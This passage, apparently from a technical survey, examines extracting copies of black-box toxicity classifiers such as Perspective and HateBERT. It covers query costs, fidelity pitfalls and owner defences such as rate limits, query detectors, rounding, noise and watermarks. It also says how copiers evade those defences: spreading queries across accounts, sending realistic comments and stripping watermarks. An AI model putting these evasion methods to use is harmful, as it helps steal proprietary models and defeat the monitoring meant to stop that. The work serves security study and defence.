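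The fast rate also requires the abstention region to be about as narrow as the error the copier is aiming for. If the region is wider, an abstention gives only a vague location, and the copy can be precise only to roughly the region's width unless the copier can find its exact edge. Gaikwad tested evasion under abstention but not copying, so it is still unknown how much the rule would help someone copy a real text classifier.

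### Following HateBERT

A linear head is the easiest part of a text classifier to copy. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) give a figure for copying a complete network, though they mainly wanted to measure how differently a classifier treats comments about different groups, using as few queries as possible.

Their target was HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained on abusive language, which they trained further to score toxicity. To give it a known bias, they flipped some of the training labels, much more often for comments about Black people than for comments about white people. They measured the target's AUROC, which is how reliably it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, within each group. The two AUROCs differed by about 0.14.

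The copy was an ordinary BERT with 110 million weights. The researchers left these fixed and trained about 1.2 million additional ones, a method called LoRA. They trained the copy on comments from the Civil Comments collection and the scores the API returned for them. Eighty per cent of the training loss depended on whether the copy put pairs of comments in the same order as the target, and the rest on the difference between the copy's scores and the target's.

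They report that the copy needed around 500 queries to "mimic" HateBERT, meaning that its individual scores agreed well with the target's and it ranked the comments in a similar order. They don't say how close the agreement must be to count as mimicking, and mimicking is not the same as fidelity. A copy whose scores were always 0.1 lower than the target's would rank the comments in the same order, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would give a different label to every comment the target scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

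Reproducing the gap between the groups took more queries, between 500 and 750. With fewer, the copy often showed which group the target treated worse but got the size of the gap badly wrong. An auditor who stopped once the scores looked similar could therefore report the wrong degree of bias.

The same paper also gives a much smaller number, 144 queries, but this is the average needed to estimate the gap to within 0.02, not to copy the classifier. A sample with fixed shares from each group took 5,956 queries for the same estimate.

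To save queries, the researchers trained two BERT models to match the scores collected so far, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. They then sent the target the comments on which the two models disagreed most. As the answers accumulated, the two estimates of the gap moved closer together, and the researchers took the midpoint. Neither model had to reproduce the target's other judgements. The method also used human toxicity labels and needed more computing time, roughly 20 to 40 seconds per query on this task.

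HateBERT was a convenient target because it is itself a BERT model. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues also applied the auditing method to GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger model that they had instructed to guess people's occupations. The true gap lay between the two estimates in only 33 to 37 per cent of rounds, compared with at least 95 per cent for HateBERT. The estimates for GPT-4.1-mini usually missed by only a little, but the result suggests that 500 queries may not be enough when the target differs more from the copy.

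### Comparing the counts

| Target | Access | Error measure | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one feature | labels, random inputs | threshold within 0.01 | about 100 |
| Threshold on one feature | labels, freely chosen inputs | threshold within 0.01 | 7 |
| Linear, 64 features | labels, freely chosen inputs | weights within 0.0001 | 900 |
| Linear, 68 features | labels, random inputs | 2.4% disagreement | 1,000 |
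| Linear, 68 features | labels, inputs chosen by ActiveThief | 0.6% disagreement | 1,000 |
| Linear, 68 features | labels and nearest opposite point | 0.1% disagreement | 1,000 |
| Linear, any number of features | label and nearest opposite point | exact boundary | 1 |
| Toxicity head, 384 features | labels, random inputs, same encoder | half the previous disagreement | 3.2 times as many |
| HateBERT | scores | similar scores and ranking | about 500 |
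| HateBERT | scores | gap between groups reproduced | 500–750 |
| HateBERT | scores and human labels | gap between groups within 0.02, no full copy | 144 |

The table's query counts for HateBERT and the linear classifier with 64 features aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that HateBERT is easier to copy. The 900 queries to the linear classifier returned only labels, and the copy recovered its weights almost exactly. The 500 queries to HateBERT returned scores, which are more informative, and the copy only behaved similarly on one collection of comments. The HateBERT copy also started from a pre-trained BERT, while the linear copies were trained from scratch.

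The percentages also come from survey records, which may contain more or fewer borderline cases than a collection of comments. Converting an error in the weights into a share of wrong verdicts requires knowing how many inputs lie close to the boundary.

None of these experiments shows how few queries would be enough to copy Perspective to a given fidelity. The DeBERTa copy learned from about 90,000 scored texts, but Leong and colleagues didn't report how well it would have done with fewer.

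## Where a copy departs from the original

The DeBERTa copy agreed with Perspective on 94.87 per cent of its test texts. That figure averages over easy and difficult comments, and part of the agreement would occur without copying, because two competent toxicity classifiers will give the same verdict on most comments.

### Measuring fidelity

The precision of a measured fidelity depends on the size of the test set. If the true fidelity is F and the copier tests n random texts, the measured value will lie within

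1.96 × √(F(1 − F) / n)

of F about 95 per cent of the time. For a fidelity of 95 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, this gives

n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

Collecting 1,825 answers takes half an hour at one query a second. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Copiers usually test on the same kind of text they trained on, so the DeBERTa copy may do worse on newspaper comments than its figure suggests. Agreement also depends on how clear-cut the texts are. Krishna and colleagues found that their copies agreed with the targets less often on held-out Wikipedia text and random words than on the ordinary test sentences, even though the copies had been trained on those first two kinds of text.

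Even a representative sample can fail to reveal that a copy does badly on one kind of comment. If 2 per cent of comments mention a religion, a sample of 1,825 contains about 36 of them. A copy that gave the wrong verdict on a third of those would lose 0.7 percentage points of overall fidelity, which is less than the margin of error.

The average also hides how unevenly the disagreements are spread. Suppose 900 of 1,000 comments are obviously harmless or obviously abusive, and the copy matches the target on 891 of them. It could match on only 59 of the other 100, little better than a coin toss, and still have a fidelity of 95 per cent. *HODA* (2021), a paper on detecting attempts to copy a model, sorts inputs into ten groups by difficulty and reports that the fidelity of every copy fell as the inputs got harder.

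For a toxicity rater, many of the hard cases lie near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the copy's scores are off by at most 0.05, the copy's verdict can differ only on comments that the target scores between 0.45 and 0.55. Other disagreements come from rare words and constructions, where the copy's score may be far off. A copier can look for both by testing the copy on equal numbers of comments from each part of the score range, and on a set for each identity group, then reporting its fidelity on each set separately.

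### Agreement without copying

Two accurate classifiers have to agree often. On Krishna and colleagues' sentiment task, the target was right about 93.1 per cent of the sentences and the copy trained on Wikipedia text about 91.4 per cent, so both must have been right on at least 84.5 per cent. The copy reached 94.9 per cent fidelity, but a classifier of the same accuracy that had never seen the target's answers would also have reached at least 84.5 per cent.

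Toxicity models from different organisations also tend to agree. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) scored five million American political tweets with Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation API. The correlation with Perspective's scores was 0.85 for Detoxify and 0.72 for OpenAI's service, which has no general toxicity score, so they used the highest of its category scores.

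These correlations don't measure how often the classifiers give the same verdict. The average tweet scored 0.19 on Perspective, 0.11 on Detoxify and 0.12 on OpenAI's API, so the same threshold would give different verdicts on many tweets. Detoxify also isn't fully independent of Perspective, because its developers trained it on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. The correlation of 0.72 is probably a better guide to how closely separately built models agree.

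*Whispering Experts* (2024), a paper on making language models less toxic, compares verdicts instead of scores. Its authors wanted a public replacement for Perspective and measured how well seven classifiers agreed with it, using Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the share of texts on which two classifiers agree and C is the share on which they would agree if each flagged its usual proportion of texts at random. The closest match, with a kappa of 0.66, was a classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and trained on data from Jigsaw. The other six, trained on other datasets, scored between 0.01 and 0.47. Several of those were built to detect hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity.

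Perspective flagged 55.7 per cent of the texts and the RoBERTa classifier 41.2 per cent, so C is 0.49, and a kappa of 0.66 corresponds to 83 per cent agreement. Anyone can download that classifier without sending Perspective a single query. A copier should only take credit for agreement beyond this baseline. If B is the baseline and F the copy's fidelity, the share of the remaining disagreement that copying has removed is

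(F − B) / (1 − B).

If the baseline on Leong and colleagues' test texts were also 83 per cent, their copy would have gained about 12 of the 17 available points, or 70 per cent. The two tests used different texts, so this is only a rough estimate.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely a network could match an image classifier without querying it. The classifier's developers had trained it on a billion Instagram pictures. A network trained only on ImageNet's public labels had a fidelity of 95.11 per cent on a lenient measure that allows five guesses per picture. The same network trained on the classifier's answers to all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures reached 96.24 per cent. The queries therefore accounted for only 1.13 points of the copy's high fidelity.

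A copy can also learn the task without learning much about the particular target. In *Bye, Bye, Maintenance Work?*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) copied nine old part-of-speech taggers, which mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using the taggers' output on a million sentences from news sites. The copies performed at most two points worse than the originals and differed from them by about four points on average. But they didn't seem to pick up the quirks of individual taggers. For example, all nine copies labelled a certain closing bracket as a noun, while the original that the researchers examined had marked it as punctuation.

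Even a copier with perfect information about the target may not reach 100 per cent agreement with it. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and Jagielski and colleagues add that graphics processors introduce small random differences. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the target's training data and settings and still reached at most 93.4 per cent. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that distilled models often give very different predictions from their originals even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly.

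### What Jigsaw lost in its own copies

Jigsaw could query its own toxicity models without limit when it distilled them. *Lost in Distillation* reports what the copies still failed to reproduce.

Chvasta and colleagues copied two originals. The first was a BERT model with 110 million weights, which they trained on the public Civil Comments collection so that others could repeat the experiment. They copied it into a convolutional network with 8 million weights, training it on the human ratings plus BERT's scores for 20 million more comments. They also trained the same small network on the human ratings alone, which gives a baseline for measuring what BERT's scores added. The second original was Jigsaw's larger private BERT, with 235 million weights, which they copied into a network with 23 million.

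They tested all five models on seven collections. The table gives the AUROC against human labels as a percentage, so 50 is no better than chance.

| Test | Public BERT | Small network, ratings only | Small network, ratings and BERT's scores | Private BERT | Copy of private BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments | 98.1 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| Short template sentences about identity groups | 99.7 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
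| The same type with random filler text | 98.3 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 |
| HateCheck, a set of diagnostic cases | 70.1 | 56.0 | 59.5 | 83.1 | 66.4 |
| Texts chosen to provoke false alarms | 65.1 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
| Sentences with swapped identity terms | 89.2 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 95.4 | 85.4 |
| Abuse without abusive words | 58.6 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 53.8 | 58.3 |

The copy of the private model did slightly better than the original on ordinary comments, but it scored almost 17 points lower on HateCheck and 10 points lower on the sentences with swapped identity terms. An owner who tested only ordinary comments would have concluded that the smaller network could replace the larger one with no loss in performance.

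With the public models, training the small network on BERT's scores for 20 million comments closed 0.6 points of the 1.6-point gap between the network and BERT on ordinary comments. It closed only 1.7 of 11.8 points when identity terms were swapped, and none of the gap on short templates. More queries would not have closed the remaining gaps, since increasing the number of scored comments beyond 10 million brought little further improvement.

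Another copy comes closer to what an outsider could make, because its extra texts were about a million public passages from Wikipedia's talk pages and the wider web. It scored 75.4 on the swapped identity terms, two points below the network trained without BERT's scores.

The swapped sentences show what changed. The scores below come from the private BERT and its copy.

| Sentence | Human label | Original | Copy |
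|---|---|---|---|
| I do not know many blacks | not toxic | 0.162 | 0.610 |
| I do not know many immigrants | not toxic | 0.017 | 0.250 |
| I wish I could date a married man | not toxic | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| lesbians being in charge are a danger to our country | toxic | 0.818 | 0.640 |
| asexuals being in charge are a danger to our country | toxic | 0.718 | 0.313 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the original gets all five right. The copy flags a harmless sentence that names a racial group and misses an attack on asexual people. Chvasta and colleagues think the copies rely more on individual words and less on context. The HateCheck results fit this explanation. The copy did worse than the original in 22 of the 29 categories, with the largest gaps on harmless sentences that negate a hostile phrase, words with swapped letters, and implied insults.

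Jigsaw had tried to prevent this by training the private BERT on about two million extra examples intended to stop it from treating identity terms as toxic, and training its copy on 1.7 million. The extra examples worked for the short templates, where the copy lost only 0.1 points, but the loss returned when the sentences contained filler text.

The study measures accuracy rather than fidelity, so it doesn't give the share of comments on which copy and original disagree. Two models with the same AUROC may also make different mistakes. Jigsaw wanted a network that took little compute to run, but an outsider can avoid that constraint, and Leong and colleagues could use the much larger DeBERTa. A larger copy may lose less accuracy, though a small version of BERT did worse than the convolutional network on six of the seven tests. The 94.87 per cent figure doesn't show whether it does, because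 it comes from a random sample of ordinary sentences, the kind of test that Jigsaw's copies also passed.

### When the target changes

A copy stays fixed once it is trained, but the owner can keep changing the target. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts and shows how much Perspective changed in less than three years. In the published scores, which date from before September 2020, 21,744 prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers sent the same prompts to the API in February 2023, 11,676 did. That is a drop of 46 per cent, though the paper reports 49.

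Perspective's verdict changed between 2020 and 2023 on about 10,300 of some 99,000 prompts, so a perfect copy of the 2020 version would have agreed with the 2023 version on only about 90 per cent of them. By this measure, the two versions differed more from each other than the DeBERTa copy, trained on the 2020 scores, differed from its target. Nearly half the prompts that a perfect 2020 copy flagged would have been false alarms by the 2023 version's standards.

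The change was largest at the top of the range. Gehman and colleagues had selected 25,000 full sentences that scored 0.75 or more, and only 5,228 still scored that high. Scores for the other attributes had also shifted, threat the most and flirtation the least, so if a copy had several heads, they would go out of date at different speeds.

Pozzobon and colleagues then looked at HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models. One of its tests has each model continue 1,000 prompts and uses Perspective to measure what fraction of the continuations are toxic. HELM scored each model when it joined the benchmark, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, the researchers rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking, which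 puts the least toxic model first. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its text had not changed.

Research results changed too. The average worst-case toxicity score for one method of making language models less toxic fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent when the researchers rescored its published output a few months later. They found no announcement explaining the difference. Jigsaw had a mailing list for changes to the API but told users it could not announce every update.

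Predicting what Perspective will do today requires fresh scores, but a frozen copy is better for comparing language models over several years because it applies the same standard every time. *Whispering Experts* uses the RoBERTa classifier partly for this reason.

A copier can detect a change in the target by resending a fixed set of texts at intervals. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend such a control set for benchmarks. If the target normally returns the same score for the same text, a few dozen texts are enough to reveal most updates. Measuring how far the copy has fallen behind requires a full test sample.

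Once Jigsaw closes the service, researchers will be able to test copies only against saved scores. Hartmann and colleagues collected theirs between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and stored the time of each query. Their collection includes 198,231 records from RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers will still be able to measure how far the DeBERTa copy differs from one of Perspective's last versions.

### Copies that are better than their targets

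A copy can also be right more often than its target. In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) produced such copies by using classifiers on a kind of text the classifiers were not built for.

The researchers wanted to tell positive from negative statements in financial documents. They sent 1,968 financial texts to the sentiment services of Google and IBM, trained a BERT model on the scores for 1,413 of them, and used 396 others to compare the copies and the services with human labels. They did the same with short film reviews. The table shows percentage accuracy, with the copies' results averaged over five runs.

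| Model | Financial texts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google's service | 68.4 | 84.6 |
| Copy of Google's service | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| IBM's service | 58.7 | 87.3 |
| Copy of IBM's service | 85.0 | 89.2 |
| Copy of both services | 89.8 | 89.8 |

The copy of IBM's service was 26 percentage points more accurate than the service itself on financial texts. The two must have given different labels to at least 26 per cent of those texts, so the copy's fidelity was at most 74 per cent. It would have been of little use to an auditor studying IBM's mistakes.

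Xu and colleagues credit this to domain adaptation, the adjustment of a model to a new kind of text. The service learned from other kinds of text, so it gets many financial texts wrong. But if its errors are scattered, most similar texts will still get the right answer, and a copy trained on all of them will learn that answer. The copier benefits from averaging in the same way as an owner who trains on ratings from people who disagree. Errors that follow a pattern don't average out, so the copy learns them too.

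Using two services helps because they make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues put both sets of answers into the transfer set, so each text appears twice. If Google gives a text 0.9 and IBM gives it 0.5, the cross-entropy for the pair is lowest when the copy answers 0.7, the average. The copy can therefore learn the right answer when one service is wrong, if the other is right and more confident.

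In another experiment, they divided one collection of film reviews into four parts and trained a separate target on each. The four targets were between 84.5 and 86.6 per cent accurate on reviews from a second collection, and a copy of all four was 89.2 per cent accurate. A single target trained on the whole first collection reached 87.9 per cent, and its copy reached 88.6 per cent.

Combining targets doesn't always help. When the researchers copied translation services on legal texts, the copy of Google's and Bing's services combined did worse than the copy of Bing's alone, probably because Google's translations of those texts were clearly weaker. The gains also depend on testing the copy on a new kind of text. Xu and colleagues note that earlier copies, which other researchers had tested on the same kind of text as their targets, did not outperform those targets.

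Human labels were still better for the financial texts. A BERT model trained on them reached 97.7 per cent, eight points above the best copy, and the researchers estimate that labelling all 1,968 texts would cost $98. For the film reviews, a copy of two targets the researchers had trained scored 91.6 per cent, about the same as the model trained on human labels, which scored 91.5 per cent. Human labels for the reviews would have cost about $481, compared with $5 for Google's answers.

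Combining models may help less with toxicity than with sentiment and translation, the tasks the study covered. Combining Perspective with Detoxify would do little to stop a copy from flagging harmless comments that name an identity group, because both models learned from Jigsaw's ratings. Detoxify's documentation warns of bias against minorities. To correct this mistake, a copier would need answers from a model that doesn't make it, or human labels for those comments.

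## What the owner can do to prevent or prove copying

The owner of a classifier can turn away suspicious callers, make the answers less informative, or mark the answers to help recognise a copy later. Because honest customers use the same API as copiers, most of these measures also make the service worse for them.

### Quotas and identity checks

A quota limits how many queries an account can send. Under Perspective's limit of one query a second, the 90,000 scores behind the DeBERTa copy take about a day to collect. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would stretch that to three months, but a newspaper with more than 1,000 comments a day couldn't use the service. The lower limit would also do little to stop copies that need few queries. The copy of HateBERT took around 500, which is half a day's allowance.

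Copiers can also open more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy abilities of the language model Claude. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. At that rate, 135 accounts could collect 90,000 toxicity scores. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

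Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. The checks take honest users' time and may exclude students or small forums that can't easily prove who they are. They don't stop a customer who registers under a real name and then trains a copy.

### Looking for unusual queries

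The owner can also examine what each account sends. The usual example of a detector that does this is PRADA, from 2019. It monitors the distribution of consecutive queries and raises an alarm when this differs from the pattern of ordinary users, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026). For example, a copier who changes one comment word by word to find the decision boundary sends long runs of nearly identical texts. The paper adds that copiers can evade such detectors by splitting their queries across many accounts, so that each looks normal.

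Copying a toxicity rater may be hard to detect, because customers normally use the service to score ordinary comments in bulk. A newspaper scores every comment it receives, and a forum that has just signed up may score its whole archive. By Jigsaw's figures, Perspective's partners each send just under two million requests a day on average, so 90,000 queries are about an hour's traffic from one partner. The owner sees the comments but not what the customer does with the scores, so a detector can't distinguish a copier who sends real comments at a normal rate from any other customer.

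Nonsense queries are easier to detect. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real queries from the artificial ones used for copying, so that the API could answer the artificial ones at random. They tested it on queries for two tasks, judging how two sentences relate and finding answers in a passage. It was right about 99 per cent of the time on both, even for strings of random words, which it had not seen in training. Its accuracy fell to 87 per cent when the artificial queries were real sentence pairs with the words shuffled.

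Another experiment used a question-answering model that could reply that a question had no answer. It gave this reply to 97 per cent of the random-word questions, and a copy trained on its replies reached an F1 of only 48.8, compared with 80.4 for the target. But a copier can see these replies and leave most of them out of the transfer set.

Krishna and colleagues recommend such filters only for tasks where copiers can't easily collect real inputs. Comments are easy to collect, so the filter would do little to protect a toxicity rater. It might also give random scores to honest customers whose users write in dialect, misspell words or mix languages.

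### Rounding the scores

An owner who can't identify copiers can give every user less information. The mildest way is to return scores with fewer decimals. The target that a copier solved with three queries has weights (2, −1) and constant 0.5. The table shows what the same queries recover when the scores are rounded.

| Decimals | Scores returned | b | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.622, 0.924, 0.378 | 0.498 | 2.000 | −0.996 |
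| 2 | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | 0.490 | 1.953 | −0.979 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.405 | 1.792 | −0.811 |

If the API rounds its answers to two decimals, the copier gets about 1.95 instead of 2 for the first weight. The verdicts hardly change, because all three numbers shrink by similar proportions. When the second feature is zero, the target's verdict flips where the first feature is −0.250, and the copy's flips at −0.251. A copier can get more precise weights by sending more queries and fitting all the answers together, because the rounding errors partly cancel out.

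Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the scores of logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack, and BigML already returned only five. Two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding worked better for some decision trees, because the attack uses scores to tell the leaves apart and rounding gives more leaves the same score. Three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the trees, but two trees required rounding to two decimals.

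Rounding affects a trained copy even less. Rounding to two decimals changes a score by at most 0.005, which is probably less than the copy's own error on most comments. Customers also lose almost nothing, since few moderators care whether a comment scores 0.87 or 0.874.

### Returning only labels

A score with two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, while a label carries at most one, so copying takes more queries when the owner withholds scores. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy two-class logistic regressions from scores. With only labels, Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries. An active-learning attack matched the target on more than 99 per cent of inputs after 827 queries, which cost 8 cents at Amazon's price.

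For logistic regressions with more than two classes, returning only labels raised the number of queries needed about a hundredfold, to 26,000 on average. Copying small neural networks with 99.2 per cent agreement took 108,200 queries on average, which would cost about $11 at the same price. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying would save money over paying for predictions at that point.

Withholding scores made much less difference for the BERT classifiers that Krishna and colleagues copied with Wikipedia text. Without scores, the copy's fidelity fell from 94.9 to 94.2 per cent on sentiment and from 82.2 to 80.9 per cent on sentence pairs. On yes-or-no questions it rose slightly, from 72.5 to 73.0 per cent. With tens of thousands of labels, as in the sentiment test, a pre-trained copy apparently doesn't need the extra detail in the scores. The loss would probably be greater with a few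 hundred queries.

Returning only labels hurts honest customers more than rounding the scores does. A forum with few moderators may want to review only comments that score above 0.9, while a children's site may want to block everything above 0.4. Moderators also use scores to decide which comments to read first, and researchers average them to compare communities or language models. Customers can't do any of this if the API returns only labels based on a threshold the owner has fixed.

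An owner could instead keep the scores hidden but let customers choose the threshold for each query. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows that customers can still check and correct the classifier's calibration if they have some human-labeled examples, using only one query per example.

Suppose human raters have labelled a comment toxic and its hidden score is 0.8, so the squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The customer picks a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and asks whether the score reaches it. The customer writes down 0 if it does and 2(1 − t) if it doesn't. A threshold of 0.5 gives 0 and a threshold of 0.9 gives 0.2. The average over all thresholds is exactly 0.04. By doing this once for each of many labelled comments, the customer can estimate the classifier's average squared error without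 seeing a score.

Multiplying the log-odds by a constant can make the scores match the human labels better, and a similar calculation finds that constant. Plaud and colleagues tested this on four language models used as two-way classifiers. With one query per example, they achieved on average more than 98 per cent of the improvement that full access to the scores would have brought. The customer can apply the correction by moving the threshold. If the constant is 0.5, a customer who wants to flag comments that are at least 70 per cent likely to be toxic would request a threshold of 0.845. This method gives less precise estimates, especially for classifiers that are often confidently wrong.

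However, an adjustable threshold also lets copiers recover much of the score. With seven queries about the same comment, a binary search finds its score to within 0.008. Even one query per comment is useful if the copier picks the threshold at random, because the answer is "toxic" with a probability equal to the score. A copy trained on enough of these answers learns the scores, just as a model trained on single human ratings learns what share of raters would object. Keeping the threshold fixed prevents this, but it also stops Plaud and colleagues' method from working.

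Withholding answers near the decision boundary has a similar drawback, since it can show a copier where the boundary is.

### Adding noise

The owner could add a random amount to each score. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A customer with a threshold of 0.7 would then get the wrong verdict 31 per cent of the time on a comment whose true score is 0.75. But a copier could send the same comment 100 times and average the scores, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.01.

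If the owner adds random noise to the scores, a copier can submit the same comment many times and average the noise out. The owner can prevent this by calculating the noise from the text with a secret key, so that the same comment always gets the same score. But the copier doesn't need to repeat comments, because training averages over similar ones. Training can tolerate this noise, since owners train their own models on human ratings, which are much noisier. The copier can also make up for the noise with more queries, while customers have to act on each individual noisy score.

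A 2019 defence cited by Diao and colleagues alters the returned probabilities to disrupt the copy's training as much as possible. The owner of a toxicity rater can alter only one number. Changing it can enlarge, shrink or reverse each adjustment to the copy's weights, but the most damaging value is hard to choose because the owner doesn't know the copy's own score.

Tramèr and colleagues also considered differential privacy, which adds randomness so that a model reveals little about any one training example. They argue that this doesn't protect the model itself. A training method that ignored its data and set every weight to zero would reveal nothing about the data, but a copier could still recover the zeros. Applying differential privacy to the weights instead might help, though they left open how that would work. They also suspected that models made by combining many smaller ones would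 be harder to copy, but did not test this.

### Watermarked answers

If prevention fails, the owner may want to prove that someone else's model is a copy, for instance to support a legal claim. One way is to have the API give wrong answers to a small, random share of queries and store those queries. A copy trained on the API's answers may memorise some of the wrong ones. The owner can later send the stored queries to a suspect model and count how often it gives the same wrong answers.

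Krishna and colleagues gave false answers to 0.1 per cent of the queries, or about 390 for the task of judging how two sentences relate. The table shows how the copies performed after different numbers of training passes through the transfer set.

| Copy | Accuracy on real sentence pairs | False answers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark, 3 passes | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| Watermark, 3 passes | 77.3% | 52.8% |
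| Watermark, 10 passes | 76.8% | 87.2% |

The mark was clear, barely affected the copy's accuracy, and worked equally well when the API returned only labels. But Krishna and colleagues note that it doesn't prevent copying, and that the owner can test only a copy that accepts outside queries. The owner couldn't test a copy that someone uses privately to find abuse that gets past the filter. A copier who expects a watermark can also remove it, for example by training a second copy on the first one's answers to different texts, or by giving random answers to any text in the transfer set.

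Planting false answers also depends on a large transfer set. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a set of 90,000 queries would receive about 90 false answers, but a set of 500 would have a 61 per cent chance of receiving none. To plant 25 in a set of 500, the owner would have to answer one query in 20 incorrectly. Even at 0.1 per cent, a service with two billion requests a day would answer two million of them incorrectly.

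Marks are also harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement when a classifier has only two labels, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Any other classifier will match a mark whenever it disagrees with the target's normal answer. The public RoBERTa classifier in *Whispering Experts* disagreed with Perspective on about 17 per cent of texts, so it would match about 15 of 90 randomly placed marks without having learned from Perspective. A copy that repeated 53 per cent of the marks would match about 48. That difference is convincing, but only if the copier leaves the marks in. A copier could compare the target's answers with those of a free toxicity classifier and delete the comments on which they differ sharply. This would also delete some of the target's genuine mistakes, which would matter to an auditor but not to a competitor.

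The owner of a language model has more room for a mark. It can spread a mark over hundreds of word choices, with each word a reasonable one. The owner of a toxicity rater can only move a number slightly. Suppose the owner raises or lowers each score by 0.02 according to a secret rule, and a copy picks up a tenth of this, or 0.002. If the copy's scores otherwise differ from the target's with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over n comments is uncertain by 0.05/√n. For the mark to stand out by three times that amount, the owner needs

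n = (3 × 0.05 / 0.002)² = 5,625

comments from the copier's transfer set, with the suspect's score for each. If the suspect returns only labels, the owner will need many more.

The owner could also check whether the suspect model makes the same natural mistakes as the target. Shared mistakes are weak evidence of copying, however, when both models may have learned them from the same public data, as with Perspective and Detoxify. Shared mistakes that no public dataset could explain would be the most convincing evidence, but copies reproduce unusual mistakes least reliably.

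### Evidence from language models in 2026

Recent tests of these defences were done on language models, which return long texts instead of a score. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with 1,000 queries per attack. In most of the tests, the target model had 72 billion weights and the copies had seven billion.

Three detectors received the queries in batches of 50. In one attack, the copier took prompts from a pool that came mostly from real chat logs, and in the other it generated them from templates and follow-up questions. The table shows the share of batches each detector flagged. MMD is the method from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector*, and SEAT checks for queries that are unusually similar to one another.

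| Detector | Prompts from the pool | Generated prompts | Harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

PRADA flagged one of only four harmless batches, so its false-alarm rate is very uncertain. The difference between the two attacks is much clearer, since MMD and SEAT caught every batch of generated prompts but almost none of the ordinary ones. This result probably carries over to classifiers better than any other in the study because the detectors looked only at the queries. A copier who sends real comments to a classifier resembles the attacker who took ordinary prompts from a pool.

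The defences that altered the target's answers were less effective. Liu and colleagues tested three that rewrite answers to make them worse training material. The largest effect was a drop of 3.5 percentage points in one copy's accuracy, and in two of the nine combinations the copy got slightly better. These methods need answers that can be worded in many acceptable ways, so they cannot be applied to a toxicity score.

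Watermarks in the text often failed to carry over to the copies. One method produced no signal in two of the three copies. Another could have led to a false accusation. Its test calculates how likely such a strong signal would be without a watermark. For one attack, that probability was about 0.00000003 whether or not the copy had learned from watermarked answers, so the test had evidently picked up something other than the watermark.

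Liu and colleagues also tested DuFFin, an ownership test that needs no watermark. It measures how often the suspect model's answers match the target's, in this case on 508 questions. The three copies matched on 25, 25 and 47 per cent of the questions, while four models that were not copies matched on between 28 and 71 per cent, the highest being a smaller model from the target's own family. The owner of a toxicity rater would face the same difficulty, and would have to compare the suspect's match rate with those of other good classifiers, not with chance.

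Copiers can also rewrite watermarked answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues translated the answers into French and back. This weakened the only watermark that had left a signal in their test, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 58 to 49 per cent. Someone copying a toxicity rater can obscure a watermark in the scores by rounding them, which barely affects the copy's quality.

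Diao and colleagues developed a defence against copiers who use many accounts. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words, so two accounts that send the same prompt get different answers. Their method links these random numbers across accounts. Each customer still gets normal, varied answers, but a copier with 50 accounts gets related answers and learns less from them. The method doesn't protect a classifier that gives everyone the same score for the same comment. A copier learns from such a classifier by sending different comments, and learns just as much if the comments are divided among accounts.

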